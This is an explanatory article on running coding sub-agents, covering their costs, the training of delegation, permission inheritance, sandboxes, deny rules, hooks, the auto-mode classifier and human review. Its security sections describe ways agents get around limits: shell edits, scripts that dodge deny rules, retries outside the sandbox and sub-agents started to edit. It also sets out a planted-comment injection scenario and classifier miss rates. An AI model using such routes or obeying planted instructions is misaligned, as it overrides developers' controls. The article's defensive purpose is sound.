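The strongest early case for running sub-agents in parallel came from search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a coordinating agent that sent several sub-agents to search the web at once. With Claude Opus 4 coordinating and Claude Sonnet 4 searching, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. In one example, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found the answer by dividing the search among sub-agents, while a single agent failed using one search after another.

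This question suits delegation unusually well. One company's board doesn't depend on another's, so the sub-agents have no shared decisions to make, and the coordinating agent can combine their lists without resolving anything like a merge conflict. A person can also check each name against a company's website. Code is harder to divide because each module has to fit the others, and harder to check because passing tests doesn't prove that a program is right, as the solar team's 27 checks showed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding tasks contain fewer parts that can truly run in parallel.

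Token use explains much of the research system's advantage. Anthropic's agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim and colleagues held the token budget equal on a related web benchmark, a coordinating agent with sub-agents did almost exactly as well as one agent. The models and questions differ, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it suggests that parallel sub-agents help with search largely because they let a system use more tokens on a question than one agent would.

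### Where the tokens go

Sub-agents can also save tokens, because an agent pays for its whole conversation again with every call, even if mostly at the cheaper cached price. Park and colleagues write the cost of one call as:

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number newly written to it, U the number of other new input tokens, and O the number of output tokens. Each is multiplied by its own price. In long sessions, cache reads made up as much as 73% of the total cost, even though they have the lowest price per token.

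Suppose the coordinating agent's conversation holds 100,000 tokens, and the endpoint survey takes 40 calls that add 60,000 more. At the price for Claude Sonnet 5 given earlier, the cached reads cost about $1.04 and the new input $0.12. The 60,000 tokens then stay in the conversation, so 50 later calls add $0.60, for a total of $1.76. A fresh sub-agent would start with about 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, the amount Park and colleagues measured for Claude Code. The same 40 calls would then cost about $0.49, and only a short report would enter the main conversation. Both totals leave out the model's output, which would cost about the same either way.

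In this example, delegation cuts the cost by almost three quarters because the sub-agent does the same work with less text in its context. Park and colleagues estimated the saving on whole benchmark runs by replaying them as if each independent subtask had carried only the context it needed. This would have saved 2% of the cost in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest. They left out handoffs and assumed that an agent with less context would have taken the same steps.

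Teams often use more tokens in practice because splitting work into smaller conversations adds overhead. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems*, teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, because several agents each have to load context, exchange messages, and write summaries for handoffs. Careless supervision can add to this, as when status checks pulled whole transcripts into Garg's session. Unlike this overhead, the extra work sub-agents may do, such as the additional testing that Lyu and colleagues observed, can improve the result.

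### Training an agent to divide work

Most coordinating agents follow instructions in their prompts about when to delegate. Anthropic's first research agents sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so the company added guidelines to the prompt on how much effort each kind of task needed. Finding a simple fact needed one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison needed two to four sub-agents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research needed perhaps more than ten sub-agents.

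Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, instead trained this judgment into a model. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), introduces Agent Swarm, in which the model splits a complex task into subproblems and works on them in parallel. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned higher rewards. It trained only the coordinating agent and left the sub-agents unchanged. One reason, according to the Prompt Engineering Guide, an online tutorial, is that the team can get the right answer even if some sub-agents did badly, so a shared reward could reinforce bad work.

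Training of this kind can fail in two opposite ways. The coordinating agent may never learn to split anything, because doing the whole job itself is a safe habit. If Moonshot rewarded it for starting sub-agents, it could start many that do nothing useful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the reward that Moonshot designed to avoid both:

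r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term rewards a good final result. The second rewards running sub-agents in parallel, so that the model tries it. The third rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete, so the model gains less from creating empty ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded. If the weights stayed above zero, the model could keep earning reward from the second and third terms by handing out trivial subtasks.

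Moonshot also counted steps along the critical path. At each stage, it added the coordinating agent's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the coordinating agent takes 4 steps and starts three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30. The total is 56 steps, but the critical path is 34. A fourth sub-agent with nothing useful to do would leave it at 34, while splitting the 30-step subtask evenly between two sub-agents would reduce it to 19. By this measure, adding sub-agents helps only if they shorten the slowest part of the work.

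According to Moonshot AI's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, its swarm of sub-agents needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent in broad searches, and cut running time by 80% in internal tests. The gain in accuracy was smaller. The model card reports that the model scored 60.6% on BrowseComp alone and 78.4% with the swarm, but a single agent that managed its context reached 74.9% without any sub-agents. Most of the improvement was therefore available without delegation. Lyu and colleagues similarly got faster progress by clearing a single agent's conversation. The Kimi figures are the company's own and concern search, not coding.

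Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents, three times as many as K2.5, though Moonshot hasn't disclosed how it changed the training. In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, the newer Kimi K3 gained from sub-agents but often didn't use them where the researchers thought it should. *From Delegation to Coordination* describes LEAD-RL, a method for research tasks that trains the sub-agents as well as the coordinator and credits each sub-agent according to what its report contributed. There is still no comparable evidence that such training helps a model divide a codebase.

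### When to delegate

Anthropic's guide for developers recommends starting with one agent. It describes teams that spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. Anthropic has found that using several agents is worthwhile mainly when it keeps the conversation cleaner, allows parallel work, or separates tools and instructions. Even then, the company expects parallel agents to be more thorough, but not necessarily faster.

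The guide also warns against dividing work by role, with one agent writing a feature and another writing its tests. Both agents need to know the same decisions, and each handoff loses some of them. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic suggests dividing by context instead, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. A separate agent can still run a finished test suite, because that takes little knowledge of how the code was written.

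Together with the measurements, this gives a rough rule for a coding job:

- Delegate a part if it produces a lot of text, needs little of the conversation and has a short answer. This can save money even when nothing runs in parallel.
- Start several writers only if their parts are independent and similar in length, the shared decisions are settled, and finishing sooner or covering more is worth roughly three times the cost.
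- If one agent stops too early or keeps reworking the same code, first give it a better check or a fresh session. Try sub-agents if that doesn't help.
- Otherwise let one agent do the work.

The multiple in the second point comes mainly from Lyu and colleagues' whole-program tasks, so a team should measure it on its own work. The team should also consider how much harm a mistake could do, since adding a second writer means sending another task message that could omit a prohibition.

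For the rate-limiting job, the rule again favours delegating the survey and leaving all the writing to one agent. With the timings assumed earlier, adding a separate test writer would shorten the job by up to eight minutes. That may be worthwhile when the developer is waiting for the result, but probably not when the job runs overnight.

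## What a sub-agent is allowed to do

The survey sub-agent in the rate-limiting job only needs to read code, but it runs on the developer's computer under an account that can also edit payment handlers and push to the shared server. An instruction in the task message may discourage the sub-agent from doing either, but the permissions set by the harness, the operating system and the Git server determine whether it can.

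### Authority as an intersection

Ideally, a sub-agent can take an action only if its parent may take it, its role permits it and its task needs it:

A_sub = A_parent ∩ L_role ∩ N_task

A_parent is the set of actions open to the agent that started it. L_role is the set that its type of sub-agent permits, and N_task is the set that this particular task requires. Suppose the developer's two prohibitions bind the coordinating agent as real limits, not just as sentences. For the handler sub-agent, whose role is to write code, the sets would look like this:

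| Action | Parent's authority | Role's limits | Task's needs | Sub-agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the 19 permitted handlers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the test suite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the limiter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edit the payments directory | No | Yes | No | No |
| Push | No | Yes | No | No |
| Start more sub-agents | Yes | No | No | No |

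The survey sub-agent's role permits only reading, so its set contains just the first action.

The parent's column protects against a mistake in the task's column. If the coordinating agent hands over the full list of 23 endpoints, it has wrongly counted payment edits among the task's needs. The intersection still leaves them out, because the coordinating agent can't give away authority it doesn't have. This is attenuation, and it holds over any number of layers because each agent's set contains the next one's:

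A_3 ⊆ A_2 ⊆ A_1 ⊆ A_0

In the earlier calculation, a rule that agents pass on in task messages had a 0.73 probability of reaching the third layer. With attenuation, a sub-agent at the third layer can't edit the payments directory even if every agent above it left the rule out of its task messages.

It is hard to know which permissions a task needs before the work begins. With too few, the sub-agent gets stuck as soon as a failing test leads to a file outside its permissions, and with too many, the restrictions protect very little.

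Permissions can also combine to allow more than they seem to. The test-writing sub-agent needs to edit test files and run the test suite. Because a test is a program, these two permissions together let it run almost any code. For example, it could write a test that changes a payment handler, and then run it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing records were also stored. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

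The compiler acted for both the operator and the user, and it used the operator's authority to carry out the user's request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would then have needed a capability for the billing records to make the request, and did not have one.

A coordinating agent can become a confused deputy when it follows an instruction that a sub-agent has copied into its report. Suppose nobody has turned the payments rule into a setting, so the agents have these permissions:

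- Survey sub-agent: {read}
- Coordinating agent: {read, edit any file, run commands, push}

If someone writes a comment in a source file telling AI tools to update the payment handlers, and a sub-agent follows it, that person gets the handlers changed without having permission to edit them.

Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because the survey sub-agent's own authority never grew. To prevent it, the coordinating agent would have to act on each part of a report with only the authority of that part's original author, but it receives everything as text in one context window. Claude Code does handle the narrower problem of approvals in software. Anthropic explained in November 2026 that no message from an agent counts as the developer's answer to a permission prompt or can change a sub-agent's permission settings.

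A sub-agent can also get around its own limits by starting other sub-agents. For example, a reviewer with no editing tool could start a general-purpose sub-agent, which gets every tool available to sub-agents, and ask it to make the edits. Anthropic therefore advises against giving the Agent tool to a reviewer that should stay read-only. Giving the reviewer a list of sub-agent types it may start wouldn't work, because Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's definition.

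### Inheritance in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (September 2026) compares Claude Code's permission modes, which determine what an agent may do without asking. A sub-agent's mode depends mainly on the main conversation's mode.

| Main conversation's mode | What runs without asking | Sub-agent's mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads | The one in its definition, except bypass |
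| Don't ask | Only tools approved in advance; the rest fail | The one in its definition, except bypass |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands a classifier approves | Plan |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Accept edits |
| Auto | Everything, subject to a classifier's checks | Auto |
| Bypass | Almost everything | Bypass |

A sub-agent whose definition sets no mode inherits the main conversation's.

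In the last three modes, Claude Code ignores the mode in the sub-agent's definition and the sub-agent inherits the session's mode, so a developer can't make a reviewer stricter than the rest of the session by giving it plan mode. Anthropic warns developers about this in its Agent SDK documentation. Anthropic said in November 2026 that interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so by default a sub-agent's own mode has no effect in those sessions.

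In a Manual session, a sub-agent's definition can widen its authority. The coordinating agent normally has to ask before each edit, but it could give the edits to a sub-agent defined with accept-edits mode, which would make them without a prompt. The developer arguably granted this authority by installing the definition, but the coordinating agent chooses when to use it.

Claude Code makes an exception for bypass mode. From version 2.1.267, a sub-agent runs in that mode only if the main conversation does, so no agent can gain bypass mode by delegating.

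A sub-agent can also have tools that its parent lacks. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as browsers and databases. A sub-agent's definition can include an MCP server that the main conversation can't reach. This keeps the tool descriptions out of the main context window, but it breaks attenuation. If the server is defined in a project's files, Claude Code limits the risk by loading it only after the developer has marked the folder as trusted. Sub-agents that come with plugins can't set their own MCP servers, hooks or permission modes.

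### Approvals that spread to the session

When a background sub-agent needs permission, Claude Code shows the request in the main session with the sub-agent's name. The developer can approve it or press Esc to deny that one call without stopping the sub-agent. Some prompts also offer a lasting approval, such as one for the rest of the session. Lasting approvals apply to the whole session, including the main conversation.

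Suppose the test-writing sub-agent asks to run a Python script, and the developer approves Python commands for the session. The developer was thinking about tests, but the coordinating agent can now also run Python without asking, and a Python script can edit payment files or push code. The sub-agent's request has given its parent more authority, which is never allowed under the formula. Approving only the single call avoids this, but the developer will see more prompts.

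Running sub-agents in parallel makes lasting approvals tempting, because several may ask for permission at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that developers reject only 3% of individual permission requests. The low rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but it suggests that a permission prompt is a weak safeguard against the rare harmful request, especially one from a sub-agent whose work the developer hasn't been following.

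### Why a reviewer with a shell isn't read-only

A tool list controls which tools a sub-agent has, not what it can do with them. Anthropic's example of a read-only code reviewer has tools for reading and searching, plus Bash, which runs shell commands. It has neither Edit nor Write. Yet each of these commands changes a file:

```
sed -i 's/old/new/' payments/refund.py
cp draft.py payments/refund.py
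python fix_handlers.py
```

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before running `sed`, `cp`, `mv` or `rm`. In accept-edits mode, it approves these commands automatically for paths in the working directory. A reviewer sub-agent without an editing tool could therefore use them to rewrite or delete a payment handler without asking the developer.

Anthropic includes the shell because the reviewer starts by running `git diff` to see what has changed. The reviewer would also need the shell to run the tests. The coordinating agent could put the diff in the task message instead, which is enough for a small change but would make the message very long for a big one.

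A reviewer limited to Read, Grep and Glob can't change files. But if the developer gives it persistent memory so that it can keep notes between sessions, Claude Code automatically enables Write and Edit to let it manage those notes. A sub-agent whose tool list looks read-only may therefore have editing tools because of the memory setting in its definition.

### Inheritance in Codex

Codex relies more on the operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026) describes a sandbox that typically limits an agent to the current workspace, with network access off by default. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI says it has similar aims in its own use of Codex: to keep the agent inside clear technical boundaries while letting developers move quickly on low-risk actions.

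These defaults enforce only one of the developer's two prohibitions. A push needs the network, so it fails unless someone approves it, but the sandbox doesn't protect the payments directory because that directory is in the workspace.

OpenAI's *Subagents* (June 2026) sets out how delegation works under these controls:

- A sub-agent inherits the session's current sandbox policy.
- A developer can give a custom sub-agent its own sandbox, such as a read-only one for a reviewer.
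- When Codex starts a sub-agent, it reapplies any choices the developer has made during the session, even if the sub-agent's definition says otherwise.
- A sub-agent's approval request can appear while the developer is looking at the main conversation. It shows which agent is asking, and the developer can open that agent's conversation before answering.
- If nobody can be asked, as in a non-interactive run, an action that needs new approval fails, and the parent receives the error.

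A Codex reviewer in a read-only sandbox can keep its shell, because the operating system blocks writes from any command. But if the developer has loosened the session's permissions by hand, Codex reapplies that choice to the reviewer. For example, `--yolo` turns off both approvals and the sandbox for the reviewer too. In both products, a permissive choice for the session can override a stricter role.

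The sandbox also can't enforce every limit a role needs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a browser debugger can write to the workspace but is told not to edit application code. The sandbox would allow those edits, so the limit depends on the agent following its instructions.

Permission profiles allow finer limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026) describes them as named policies that set which files commands can read or write and which network addresses they can reach. A profile could protect the payments directory and leave the rest of the repository open.

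However, if any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the older settings instead of the default profile, unless an administrator controls which profiles are allowed. Codex loads custom sub-agent definitions as configuration, and OpenAI's sample definitions contain that setting. A developer who copies one should check that the payments rule still works for that sub-agent.

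### Deny rules

In Claude Code, the developer can write both prohibitions as deny rules in the settings:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(payments/**)", "Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

Deny rules apply to the main conversation and every sub-agent in every mode, including bypass. The only exception Anthropic describes for denied commands is an installed extension called a mod, which can still approve some calls that a rule would block. Unlike an instruction given in the conversation, a deny rule still applies if an agent doesn't repeat it or the harness leaves it out of a summary.

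The rules have to go in the settings, because a sub-agent's own list of forbidden tools is less precise. If the developer adds `Bash(git push *)` to that list, Claude Code takes away the entire shell. This prevents pushing, but it also stops the sub-agent from running tests.

A deny rule for the shell matches the command as the agent wrote it. The rule above stops `git push origin main`, but not a script called `release.sh` that runs the same push. Similarly, a rule about edits can't cover every program that might write to a payment file. Deny rules are therefore good at stopping an agent that doesn't know about the prohibition and acts in the usual way, which is probably the most common way for the rate-limiting job to go wrong. They are less reliable when the agent looks for another way after its first attempt fails.

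### Hooks

A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. It receives the details of the call and can block it. Hooks can make finer distinctions than rules. For example, a hook could allow pushes to a test server and block all other pushes. A hook in the settings applies to every sub-agent, while one in a sub-agent's definition runs only when that sub-agent is active.

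Anthropic's example is a sub-agent that may only read from a database. A hook runs before each shell command and blocks the command if it contains a word such as INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE. The sub-agent is also instructed to refuse requests to change data, so the hook is a backup in case it doesn't follow that instruction.

But the search looks at words and doesn't know what a query does. It blocks this harmless query because of the word in quotation marks:

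```
SELECT * FROM log WHERE action = 'delete'
```

Anthropic's script for blocking SQL commands that change data allows a SELECT that calls a stored function, even if that function deletes rows. The shorter of the two published versions also doesn't check for `REPLACE`, so it would let through MySQL's `REPLACE INTO`, which can overwrite existing rows.

Hooks can also fail without blocking anything. On macOS and Linux, this happens if the developer forgets to make the script executable. If the developer hasn't marked the project folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in the sub-agents' definitions but still runs the sub-agents. A simple way to test a hook is to ask the sub-agent to attempt a forbidden action on test data.

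### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts what a process can do, however the command is worded. If the payments directory is read-only inside the sandbox, `sed`, a Python script and a faulty test will all fail to write to it. If the sandbox blocks access to the Git server, `release.sh` can't push.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the Edit tool. The payments rule therefore needs both a deny rule to stop the editing tools from changing the files and a file restriction to stop shell commands from changing them.

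A sandbox allows bad edits as well as good ones inside its boundary. Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory. By default, an agent can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule or bypass mode can approve this without a prompt. The developer has to turn on strict sandbox mode to prevent these retries.

### Auto mode's review

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. Claude Code first applies the deny rules and most of the other permission rules. It then approves reads and ordinary file edits in the working directory, and sends most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, to the classifier. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request or seem to follow hostile text. If the classifier returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

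The classifier checks delegated work at three points:

1. Before a sub-agent starts, the classifier reviews the task message and can block the delegation.
2. While the sub-agent works, its actions go through the same sequence of checks as the coordinating agent's.
3. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report. If it finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning at the top.

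The first check can catch a dangerous task message, but the message about 23 endpoints would probably pass because nothing in it looks dangerous. The third check comes after the sub-agent has acted, so it can keep the coordinating agent from building on a bad result but can't undo a push.

In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md files and the agent's tool calls, apart from reads and searches. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But it might also block a sensible command because the reason for the command was in a result it didn't receive, such as the contents of a file.

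The classifier enforces the developer's rule against pushing much more strongly than the rule about payments code. By default it allows pushes to the repository the agent is working in, but it blocks them if the developer says "don't push". It never reviews ordinary edits in the working directory, so a sub-agent can change a payment handler with the Edit tool without any check. If the sub-agent uses a Python script to make the same change, the classifier does review it.

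Anthropic recommends a deny rule even for pushes if the developer needs a guarantee. The classifier rereads the developer's messages from the transcript at each check, so a prohibition stated only there can disappear when the harness summarises the conversation. A prohibition in CLAUDE.md should last longer because the classifier receives that file separately.

Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the classifier in *Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The 17% represents only about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed how the classifier runs, and current rates may differ.

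Small error rates add up when many agents are working. If ten sub-agents each overreached once, and the classifier missed each case independently with probability 0.17, the chance of stopping all ten would be:

0.83^10 ≈ 0.16

In a job that sends 200 harmless actions to the classifier, the chance of at least one wrong block would be:

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

Blocking an acceptable action does less harm than letting an agent overstep its authority, because the blocked agent receives a reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking the developer for approval again.

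Whether auto mode makes a session safer depends on what it replaces. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, where nothing reviews most actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands. For 43%, the rule allowed an interpreter such as Python, which amounts to allowing nearly any command, and another 5% allowed every command outright. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside while it is on, so it adds a check for these developers, but it removes one for someone who read every request carefully in Manual mode.

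### Credentials

The harness and the sandbox only control what happens on the developer's computer. The Git server checks the credential sent with each command, such as a password, key or token. Sub-agents usually run under the developer's own account, so their commands can often use the developer's credentials. The server then can't distinguish a push by the developer from one by the coordinating agent or a sub-agent. By default, auto mode also lets an agent read a project's credentials from a `.env` file and send them to the service they belong to.

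Suppose the developer's token can read and write 40 repositories and is valid for 90 days. A survey sub-agent that leaks it exposes all 40 for up to three months, although its task was to read one repository for four minutes. A token that can only read that repository and expires after an hour would expose far less. It would also enforce the ban on pushing more reliably than any control on the developer's computer, because the server would refuse a push whether it came from `git push`, `release.sh` or a Python script, provided the agent couldn't find another credential.

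Some services already issue such tokens. GitHub, for example, gives registered applications tokens that expire after an hour, and the application can limit them to certain repositories and to read-only access. In Claude Code, the developer can put a narrow token in the configuration of an MCP server that only one sub-agent uses. This feature breaks attenuation, but it can also keep a credential away from the other agents. A Git token normally covers whole repositories, though, so it can't protect the payments directory.

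Giving each sub-agent its own token by hand takes too much work when an agent starts ten of them. Token exchange automates this. The standard for it, RFC 8693, dates from 2020, and several identity products support it. A program presents a token it already has to an authorisation server and asks for another, perhaps with fewer permissions or for a different service. The new token can identify both the person and the program acting for that person:

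```
{
  "sub": "developer",
  "scope": "repo:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "survey-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here the survey sub-agent is acting for the developer, and the coordinating agent is an earlier actor in the chain. The Git server could record that a sub-agent made the request, instead of attributing it to the developer alone. The standard requires the server to base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so any narrowing of permissions depends on the authorisation server's policy.

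South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a fuller arrangement based on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "sign in with" buttons. An agent would present one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a third that records what the user has authorised it to do. They also want software to translate ordinary-language permissions into access rules that a person can inspect. This would suit an instruction such as "do not touch the payments directory", as long as the developer checked that the resulting rules covered the right files.

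In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind make attenuation a general principle: an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions which that part needs. They suggest tokens based on macaroons, a design that Google researchers published in 2014. A macaroon lets its holder add restrictions without contacting the server that issued it. The server starts with a secret key k and computes a signature, and each restriction produces a new one:

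s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the API repository")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

HMAC is a keyed checksum that nobody can practically reverse. The coordinating agent gives the survey sub-agent the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The sub-agent can add a third restriction by computing s₃. It can't remove "read only", because it would need s₁ to make a valid token without it. The server knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every restriction.

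This builds attenuation into the token, so it doesn't depend on agents behaving well. But the server must be able to check each restriction, and a Git server that doesn't support protected directories can't enforce limits on them. Anyone who steals a macaroon can also use it within its limits. Tomašev and colleagues propose an untested framework, so there is no evidence yet on how often agents would choose restrictions that are too tight or too loose.

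Standards bodies are working on related problems. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been drafting ways to carry a user's identity and permissions through a chain of services and across organisations. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents and asked for comments. For now, a developer who wants to enforce both prohibitions has to combine a read-only Git token with deny rules and a sandbox that protects the payments directory.

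## Who reviews the work and who answers for it

A sub-agent can stay within its permissions and still write bad code, such as a rate limiter that locks out a whole office. A reviewer therefore has to read each change before it enters the shared code, but parallel sub-agents can produce changes faster than people can read them.

### More changes than one person can read

Suppose eight sub-agents each finish 1.5 changes an hour, or 12 in total. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, one person can review 4 an hour, and the backlog grows by 8 every hour. After six hours, 48 changes are waiting, which would take another 12 hours to review. At this pace, one reviewer can keep up with only two or three sub-agents.

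To clear all 12 changes each hour, the reviewer can spend only five minutes on each. People usually get there in one of three ways:

- **Larger batches.** Three changes in one pull request mean fewer approvals but no less code. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, gives the example of a pull request with 3,140 changed lines in 47 files. Bugs are hard to spot in a change that size, and if it bundles unrelated edits, the team can only undo them all together. In the rate-limiting job, an edit to a payment handler could go unnoticed among 19 similar edits that the developer wanted.
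- **Shallower reading.** The reviewer checks the names, the formatting and the test results. This can reveal a missing test, but probably not that one handler passes a network address where the limiter expects an API key.
- **Approval by habit.** After dozens of harmless changes, the reviewer approves the next one unread. Any fault can get through, and the project's history will still show that a person approved it.

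The reviewer could instead let the backlog grow, but then comments arrive after other agents have built on the code. Automated checks can clear some changes without human review, but in this example they would have to clear two thirds of them.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and Claude Code, and by the end of that period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

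| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI accounted for only part of the rise. The researchers' main estimate, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, is 1.46 times.

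The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If the shares in the table cover the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the data can't show whether they did.

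The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell only because fewer pull requests went through human review.

### Why steady revert rates don't prove steady quality

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss a lot.

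A revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. A developer who learned that the rate limiter was locking out an office would probably just fix the line that identifies the client, so the fault would not appear in the revert figures. Code that is hard to maintain doesn't appear there either. Rapid growth in the number of changes can also lower the share of reverts for a while, because new changes count immediately and any reverts come later.

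Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They also checked whether developers who submitted AI-written pull requests had to open a bug fix in the same repository within 14 days. These developers were hardly more likely to do so than to open a pull request for a new feature. But this check misses faults that other people fixed or that surfaced later.

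AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review and drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written ones didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra rework.

Other research that He and colleagues cite is mixed. Agent-written pull requests merged faster in some studies, though projects accepted fewer of them. Agent-written code also tends to need more rewriting, but one controlled experiment found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to build on. Thoughtworks cites an industry review in which 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded human review, but that figure is second-hand and doesn't show whether those changes had more defects.

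### Four possible reviewers

| Reviewer | What it has to go on | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent that wrote the code | Its task message, the code and its own reasoning | Its own false assumptions, and rules missing from the task message |
| The coordinating agent | The developer's request and the reports | Anything the reports leave out, unless it opens the files |
| A separate agent with an empty context | The changed code and its review instructions | Reasons and prohibitions that nobody passed on |
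| A person | The code, and often knowledge of the product and its users | Details in long or repetitive changes |

The sub-agent can run the tests and fix obvious errors with little effort before anyone else spends time on the change. But it is a poor judge of whether the work is finished, as the unsupported claims in Yang and colleagues' sample show.

Unless it started forks, the coordinating agent is the only agent sure to have received the developer's own words. It can check the list of changed files against the two prohibitions in seconds. But it also wrote the task messages, so if it assigned all 23 endpoints by mistake, it may see 23 edited handlers as a success. It may also pass on results without checking them, as agents did in Ding and colleagues' benchmark.

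A separate reviewer starts without the author's reasoning, and because it only reads, it fits Yan's advice to have a single writer. But in Smyth and colleagues' review jobs, even agents that opened every file missed about a third of the planted defects. The coordinating agent should give the reviewer the developer's request and prohibitions but not the author's arguments for the solution. The reviewer can then notice a forbidden edit without adopting the author's assumptions.

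A person is best placed to decide what the product should do, such as whether a rate limiter should count requests by user or by API key. With five minutes for review, that person would do better to read the task message, the list of changed files, the limiter and one or two handlers than to read 19 nearly identical edits. A script can confirm that the other handlers make the same call.

### Do models from one family share blind spots?

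Reviewer agents often run on the same model as the agent that wrote the code. If that model can't detect a certain kind of bug, starting the reviewer with an empty context won't help it find one.

Suppose a quarter of all bugs are of a kind the model never notices, and each reviewer independently finds 80% of the rest. One reviewer then finds 60% of all bugs:

0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60

Two reviewers find 72%:

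0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.72

Two reviewers that each found 60% would together find 84% if they had no shared blind spot, but with it, even a hundred reviewers can't find more than 75%.

There is some indirect evidence of such overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. When two AI reviewers assessed the same paper, 20.9% of their criticisms made the same point about the same part of it, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. Two reviewers may make the same criticism because it is right, and the overlap doesn't show what both missed. The misread proofs in Smyth and colleagues' study come closer to showing a shared blind spot.

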